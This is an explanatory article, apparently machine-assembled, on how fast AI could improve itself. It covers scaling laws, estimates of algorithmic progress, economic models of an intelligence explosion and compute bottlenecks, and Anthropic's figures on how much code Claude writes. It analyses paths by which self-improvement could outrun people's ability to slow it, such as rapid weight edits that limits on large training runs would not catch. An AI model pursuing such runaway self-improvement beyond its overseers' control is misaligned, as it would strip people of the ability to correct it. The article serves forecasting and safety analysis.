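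The records of how the agents worked are more informative than the two verdicts. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their API credit unspent, so a shortage of time or money doesn't explain the failures. The agents had also been told about many of the problems that the human reviewers identified, because these appeared in the automatic reviews. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

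They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires this kind of open-ended research rather than improving a measurable score. The formula for the kernel applies here too. If engineering takes up 60% of a project and agents do it instantly, the project takes 40% as long, so research moves 2.5 times as fast. If engineering takes up only 20%, research moves 1.25 times as fast.

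## How much past progress came from data, compute and algorithms

AI agents can already speed up training by rewriting the training code. How far a chain of such improvements could go depends partly on what drove AI's past progress. If most of it came from larger training runs and more human-written text, a system that can only improve its own methods has less room to improve.

### What more compute and data buy

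In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token, measured as −ln p. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β along with E.

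The cheapest way to halve the reducible loss is to halve both terms. That requires 2^(1/α) times as many weights and 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so it has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/α + 1/β)

The exponents published in 2022, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, imply 7.7 times as many weights and 11.9 times as many tokens, or about 91 times the compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found that this fit was faulty. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, and rounding the exponents for publication added to the error. Using 240 data points recovered from a plot in the original paper, they got exponents of 0.348 for weights and 0.366 for tokens. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 7.3 times as many weights and 6.6 times as many tokens, or about 49 times the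 compute. Halving it twice takes about 2,400 times the compute.

Hoffmann's team also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With Epoch's values, the formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would lower the loss to 1.90, raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.0%. Growing the network without adding text would leave about half of the reducible loss, even at infinite size.

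The factor of 49 is less certain than the shape of the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports DeepMind's main advice to increase weights and tokens at the same rate. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that fitting choices can change the conclusions, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that mostly predicts untested sizes better. The biggest discrepancy comes from small models, whose reducible loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), compared with −0.154 for DeepMind's models. With an exponent of −0.093, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute.

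### How quickly methods have improved

Algorithmic progress usually means a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Most estimates of it include gains from everything except compute, such as better training data.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result depends on the chosen level of performance. New methods seem to add little at an easy level, which old methods can reach with slightly more compute, but seem to explain nearly all the progress at a hard level, where old methods might need impossible amounts.

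The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. They fitted a version of the scaling law in which every weight and token counts for more each year to results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year and 22,000-fold over the whole period. The compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, methods and data quality contributed nearly 40% of the combined growth.

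Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. They placed all the models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b stands for the quality of its methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in size and compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

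e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Leading models gained 0.55 a year on this scale. Better methods and data thus account for slightly more than half of recent progress, though the estimate of their contribution ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. Small changes in loss also matter on this scale. Training with 49 times the compute adds 0.65, about 60% of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

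The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper measures how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and fitted a line to show how fast the required compute fell.

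| Estimate | Models compared | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published models, 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | Index of 10 benchmarks | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

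The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores can rise faster than the ability to predict text, because developers choose data and later training stages that help with the kinds of task in benchmarks. Matching an existing model is also easier than building the best one, because a small model can learn from a larger one's output, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT. A developer that already has the best model has no better one to copy, so the speed at which other models catch up is weak evidence of how fast a leading AI could improve itself.

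Another reason is that the estimates are noisy. Scher's separate levels gave yearly gains between 2-fold and 30,000-fold. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a spread makes the method unreliable, and that two models with unusually wasteful training drove the result. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the critic withdrew the objection about the two models but not the one about the spread.

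The threefold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods using published results.

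Epoch's essay still gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A direct comparison supports at least the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked more directly for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small networks with and without various modern components and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch to the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly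 overlap. Including published estimates for data, tokenisers and one further change in architecture brings the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

They then varied the size of the networks. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network it replaced, to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. If both curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352 times when it is scaled the way developers first scaled it.

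The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one network's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.08 and another's as compute to the power −0.10. To match the second's loss, the first needs compute proportional to the second's raised to the power 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. Each time the second network's compute grows 10,000-fold, its advantage grows tenfold, even if neither network's algorithm changes.

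The gain from Hoffmann's advice on balancing weights and tokens also grows with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks, partly because they had studied small ones. The mistake made little difference at first, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 it would have made training take 3.7 times as much compute. The other inventions in their final calculation contributed a factor of 2.6. All the gains, including the Transformer's, multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of that total.

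In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain how this affects the yearly estimates. If everybody had switched to Transformers in 2018 and changed only their size from then on, the usual statistical method would still find algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern Transformers of growing size. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all against a plain Transformer.

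*Algorithmic progress in language models* had allowed for changes in the exponents and reported that their effect was negligible. But its data came from published models, and newer models tended to use more compute, so such changes would have been hard to detect. The controlled experiments are better evidence that some gains grow with scale. The figure of 352 is much less certain, because it comes from extrapolating results for LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ operations to about 100,000 times as much compute. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers.

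### How much of the gain is better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the usual estimates credit algorithms with much progress that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which include large amounts of generated mathematics and code. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and he estimates that two of the main suppliers of this material each earn around $1 billion a year. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training both old and new model designs on old and new data.

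A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did nearly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a set of pages recommended by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models by pairing recipes with collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

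Newer data and newer recipes together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the separate gains cannot simply be multiplied.

Larger models might show a different balance, because they can absorb more mediocre text, whereas small models have little capacity and benefit from careful filtering. Many changes to training recipes matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up at 10¹⁹ operations. The benchmarks also consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favours some collections over others. The Pile, a diverse collection that includes patents and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText.

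Karpathy reported that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold. Byrnes estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5 and more efficient use of the chips 2.5. These are guesses, and Byrnes stresses that he has no experience of training language models, but they are compatible with Patel and Han's measurements.

Data improvements could still be part of a self-improvement loop. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that automated researchers could test many of these improvements by training small models on different selections of text. But most of the collections in their experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from choosing better parts of a fixed stock must eventually run out. Answers written by experts add new information from people. Generated data might replace some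 of these answers, particularly where a program can check the results, but Patel and Han did not test generated data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such a loop but not stop it.

### What an AI with fixed compute could find

An AI that cannot get more compute could still run many small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the papers that introduced them used. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and require only a short test.

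All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in little more than a day. Leading training runs in 2025 used roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, or 250,000 to 2.5 million times as many.

However, Barnett counted only the compute that researchers reported in successful papers. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work that each paper built on and most of the later tests on large models. A commenter under the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that with less compute, researchers would never have done the trial and error that produced most of these ideas. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

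Small experiments can also give misleading results, as OpenAI's did in 2020. Epoch's essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method that looks useless in a small network may also excel in a large one. An AI with a budget of 10²⁶ operations could try a million ideas in small experiments, but only one at full size.

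Even a good method may not deliver its full benefit without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute fails to keep up with them. Fixed compute would at least end the automatic gains from existing methods such as the Transformer, whose lead over the LSTM grows with compute. Byrnes estimates that improvements to learning methods, excluding the Transformer and the better balance of weights and tokens, total less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Forecasts of takeoff speed that start from a threefold or tenfold yearly gain may therefore count progress from growing compute as progress from research.

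A new architecture could change this abruptly. If it improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, developers could get the full advantage without waiting years, because they already have the compute to use it. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was concentrated in a few such transitions, so the next one is hard to predict from a smooth trend.

### Learning from as little data as a person

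People show that it is possible to learn from much less data. By the age of 20, a person has heard and read perhaps 200 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 75,000 times as many. According to Epoch's version of the scaling law, a Transformer trained on only 200 million tokens could not get its loss below about 3.7, however large it was, while Chinchilla's was 1.97. This estimate applies the formula to far less text than DeepMind tested, and training repeatedly on the same text would lower the loss somewhat, but the gap is so large that a more precise formula would be unlikely to close it.

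If an AI system discovered how to learn as efficiently as people do, a shortage of new text would no longer hold it back much. One objection is that this comparison leaves out most of what people learn from. Children also see, touch and move things, and can ask about whatever confuses them. Evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, which may have served some of the same purpose as pre-training a network.

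People's advantage in compute, if they have one, is also much smaller than their advantage in data. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Over 20 years, that is about 6 × 10²³ operations, nearly the same as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. A leading training run in 2025 used between 16 and 160 times as many. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. A method as efficient as the brain's might therefore greatly reduce the data an AI needs without reducing the compute much.

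Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that needs little of either, and thinks it could become superhuman very suddenly. He thinks the history of language models shows that researchers soon get close to the best one approach can do, so large gains have to come from a different approach. Millidge draws a more cautious conclusion from the same gap. Companies still pay experts to cover one skill after another, which suggests to him that today's models lack something essential in how people learn. He now expects human-level AI somewhat later than he did.

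## What economic models say about takeoff speed

People did nearly all the research behind AI's past progress, so the pace of that progress alone cannot show how fast AI would advance if it did its own research. A forecast also needs a model of how much each improvement helps with the next.

The simplest is the one Yudkowsky took from nuclear physics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where each unit of improvement leads to k more units. Over all later rounds, one initial unit adds up to

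1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units for k = 0.5 and 10 units for k = 0.9. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone adds 117 units. Even a k below 1 can matter a lot, because every improvement people make is multiplied by 1/(1 − k).

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a measure similar to k, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. This measure can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. With k = 1.02, for instance, ten rounds raise the gain per round by only 22%. People can also make rapid progress without much help from AI while k is well below 1. As research gets harder, k can fall below 1 again and end the acceleration.

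### Scaling laws and the value of k

Nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's paper, Beren Millidge used scaling laws to estimate k. Each equal reduction in a language model's loss requires more compute and data than the last, so he inferred that k is below 1 and that scaling up existing models was unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff. He also did not expect k to jump just above human level, because the scaling exponents stay nearly constant over many orders of magnitude.

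This argument covers what a system gains from more compute, but not research that makes better use of the same compute, which Millidge considered the least understood case. Suppose an AI discovers a training method that is as effective as doubling the compute. With the exponent of −0.154 from DeepMind's experiments, the reducible loss falls by only 10%. But the method may also let a smaller network match the old one, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Whether they find the next such method sooner depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which a scaling law does not measure.

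The value of k also depends on how improvement is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives chess as an example. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, but every 400 rating points multiply a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Likewise, returns that diminish when measured by loss could be constant or increasing when measured by the ability to do research.

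### When ideas get harder to find

Many economic models avoid measuring intelligence and instead track the efficiency of AI software, A. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. A common starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower values mean researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is constant and β is positive, the percentage growth of A slows as A rises.

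Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The amount of labour is then L = CA, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter

r = λ/β

is above 1. In steady growth, r is the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling provides enough extra research labour to make the next one faster, with no new hardware.

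Ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, research effort grew by about 7% a year and chip density by about 35%, so r was about 5. No explosion followed because people, rather than the chips, were doing the research.

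The value of r for AI software is very uncertain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, concluded from studies of past software progress that it could well be above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

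The range covers radically different futures. When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives the following times:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 months | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | 6.3 months |
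| 3.6 | 0.61 months | 2.5 months |

Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the limit that software must eventually approach. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Compressing 30 years into one would require efficiency to rise by about 30 orders of magnitude, or a new approach that makes AI far more capable without much more effective compute. They think such a leap would more likely come from a new approach.

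These forecasts assume that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many tasks that depend on each other, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks left to people. In the extreme case, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can then go at most ten times as fast, however much AI labour is available. Further acceleration requires AI that can take over the remaining tasks.

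### Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop the loop

Jones's model leaves out the computers on which researchers test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

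Here F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, each unit of labour needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

If γ = 0.5, compute stays fixed and labour increases by a factor of 1,000, the rise in output depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2. At σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so output rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266.

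Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when such a model produces explosive growth with fixed hardware. The last column translates their conditions into r:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | Ideas that get easier to find |
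| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | Ideas that get easier to find |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit | r above 2 |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit | r above 1 |

Below an elasticity of 1, extra labour can raise research output only up to a ceiling. Growth could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a constant number of human researchers would be enough. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Research could still speed up temporarily, by as much as 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8, until ideas became harder to find.

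To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. A company that minimises its costs chooses inputs so that

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of compute. The estimate was σ = 2.58. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies would then use 10^2.58 ≈ 380 times as much of it per employee. At that elasticity, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

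But leading models also grew enormously over those years, and an experiment on a small network may not show what works in a large one. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which uses the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models as the input instead of raw compute. Each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

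Both estimates have serious weaknesses. The high one attributes growth in compute to falling prices, but that growth may have had other causes, such as new investment and the discovery that larger models work better. Prices fell as training runs grew, so these explanations are hard to separate in the data.

A more basic problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which made the number of large experiments a company could run constant. They warn that this assumption could make the result badly wrong. Their second regression also controls for training compute, from which they had calculated research compute. If headcounts had never changed, this regression would have given an elasticity of exactly zero, whatever the true value.

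Even the ratio of one to three is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but there is little evidence that it did.

The dispute also depends on how much AI researchers could learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant factor like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if the factor kept growing because AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, extra labour could remain useful. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in two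 leading models needed no more than eight chips, which makes this more plausible, although his count left out failed attempts.

Neither reading is much evidence about a world with 1,000 times the research labour. The companies in the data employed human researchers, whose numbers grew alongside the companies' compute, and no company has ever had far more researchers than it had compute for.

### How long each round takes

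A training run that takes three months allows at most four rounds a year, however much each successor improves. Equations such as Jones's don't include this limit, because in them improvements take effect immediately. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about nine months, which is called a singularity in mathematics.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such a singularity requires rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so there can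 be no singularity however large the gain from each round.

A simplified model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of a minimum doubling time. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a doubling can never take less than three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years, and from then on speed grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year instead of becoming infinite.

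Better methods can shorten a training run as well as improve its result. If algorithms become 100 times as efficient, a developer can repeat a 90-day run in less than a day, or spend 90 days on a run with 100 times the effective compute. The developer can also split the gain, with a nine-day run that uses ten times the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use part of their software progress to train faster, and their broad conclusions stayed the same. The need to retrain therefore slows an explosion more than it prevents one, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

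Weight edits would help most with this limit. If an edit took six hours to find and test, 360 rounds would fit into a 90-day training run. If each round improved the network by just 0.19%, the chain would double its performance. Each cycle of improvement would take hours instead of months, and developers could not slow the chain down by limiting large training runs alone.

The edits so far do not behave this way. Chains in which a model edited itself mostly gained little after a few rounds, and faster rounds only bring such a chain to its limit sooner. Very small gains also take a long time to confirm. Confirming a gain of 0.2 percentage points on a test could take about 5 million examples by the formula in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, so testing might replace training as the slowest step.

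*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about scaffolds. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out unless the model changed too. New pre-training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The paper describes a plausible course in which growth accelerates while AI shortens each round of improvement, then continues at a fast but constant rate once the rounds reach their minimum length, until it meets some limit.

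An explosion could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues broke the feedback loop into steps that companies could measure. In their basic model, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find more efficient algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating with all outside inputs fixed if

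(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e ≈ 2.72 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one more ECI point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

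To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. Even if that figure is right, their speed rose by only (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

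A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. These numbers give a product of about 0.56, which works like k in Yudkowsky's model. If the product stayed constant, the feedback would eventually multiply the growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

The conclusion is also fragile. Changing one assumption at a time in their formula gives the following results, which are not in their paper:

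| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% | No |
| AI makes staff twice as fast, not four times | 15% | 4% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% | Yes |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Research inputs grow tenfold a year | 32% | 9% | No |

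The third row matters because the average doesn't show any recent change. AI that can finish a whole experiment probably adds more per point than AI that completes lines of code, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response to be rising. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, though part of that gain may depend on growing compute. Research inputs may have started growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

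The staff's estimate of their own speed probably overstates how much faster research has become, because people tend to overrate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, progress soon depends on the others, as with the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up. Cunningham and colleagues call this short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They cite METR's experiments with the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% reduction in training time takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run.

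The acceleration could also be limited to a few kinds of task. AI might become far better at shortening training runs and writing mathematical proofs, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at tasks that nobody can score automatically. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while the wider economy changed little. That would not count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, which is based on how fast world output doubles.

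Revenue creates a slower feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, this loop can sustain an acceleration even if research feedback is too weak to do so alone. The loop continues only while companies can keep buying chips, power and land for data centres. In the United States, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

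Past methods may have worked best at large scale because researchers expected ever larger training runs and looked for methods that suited them. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs instead. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid self-improvement with fixed compute may still be possible, although past progress provides little evidence about it.

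Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that better data would not remove the uncertainty, because whether growth explodes depends on the returns to research at every later level of capability, and today's measurements cover only the present level. For example, growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching one.

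Companies could still narrow the uncertainty considerably. The most informative test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

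## What is observed inside AI companies, and what researchers expect

Economic models of takeoff depend on how much a more capable AI speeds up research on its successor, and AI companies hold most of the data on that. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their own figures, and METR examined Anthropic's internal records. These figures measure how much code AI writes, how often it completes tasks, or how fast new models improve. Code output and task completion can rise steeply while the pace of model improvement barely changes.

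### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines that it could trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. The figure does not measure Claude's share of all the work, since engineers still decide what to build and review the result.

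The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but the company had put it off and probably would not have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

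Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks the eightfold rise is informative. He argues that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple calculation, which is not Kwa's, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine according to the formula K^γ L^(1−γ) from the economic models. If the amount of code rises eightfold, the researcher's output rises by a factor of

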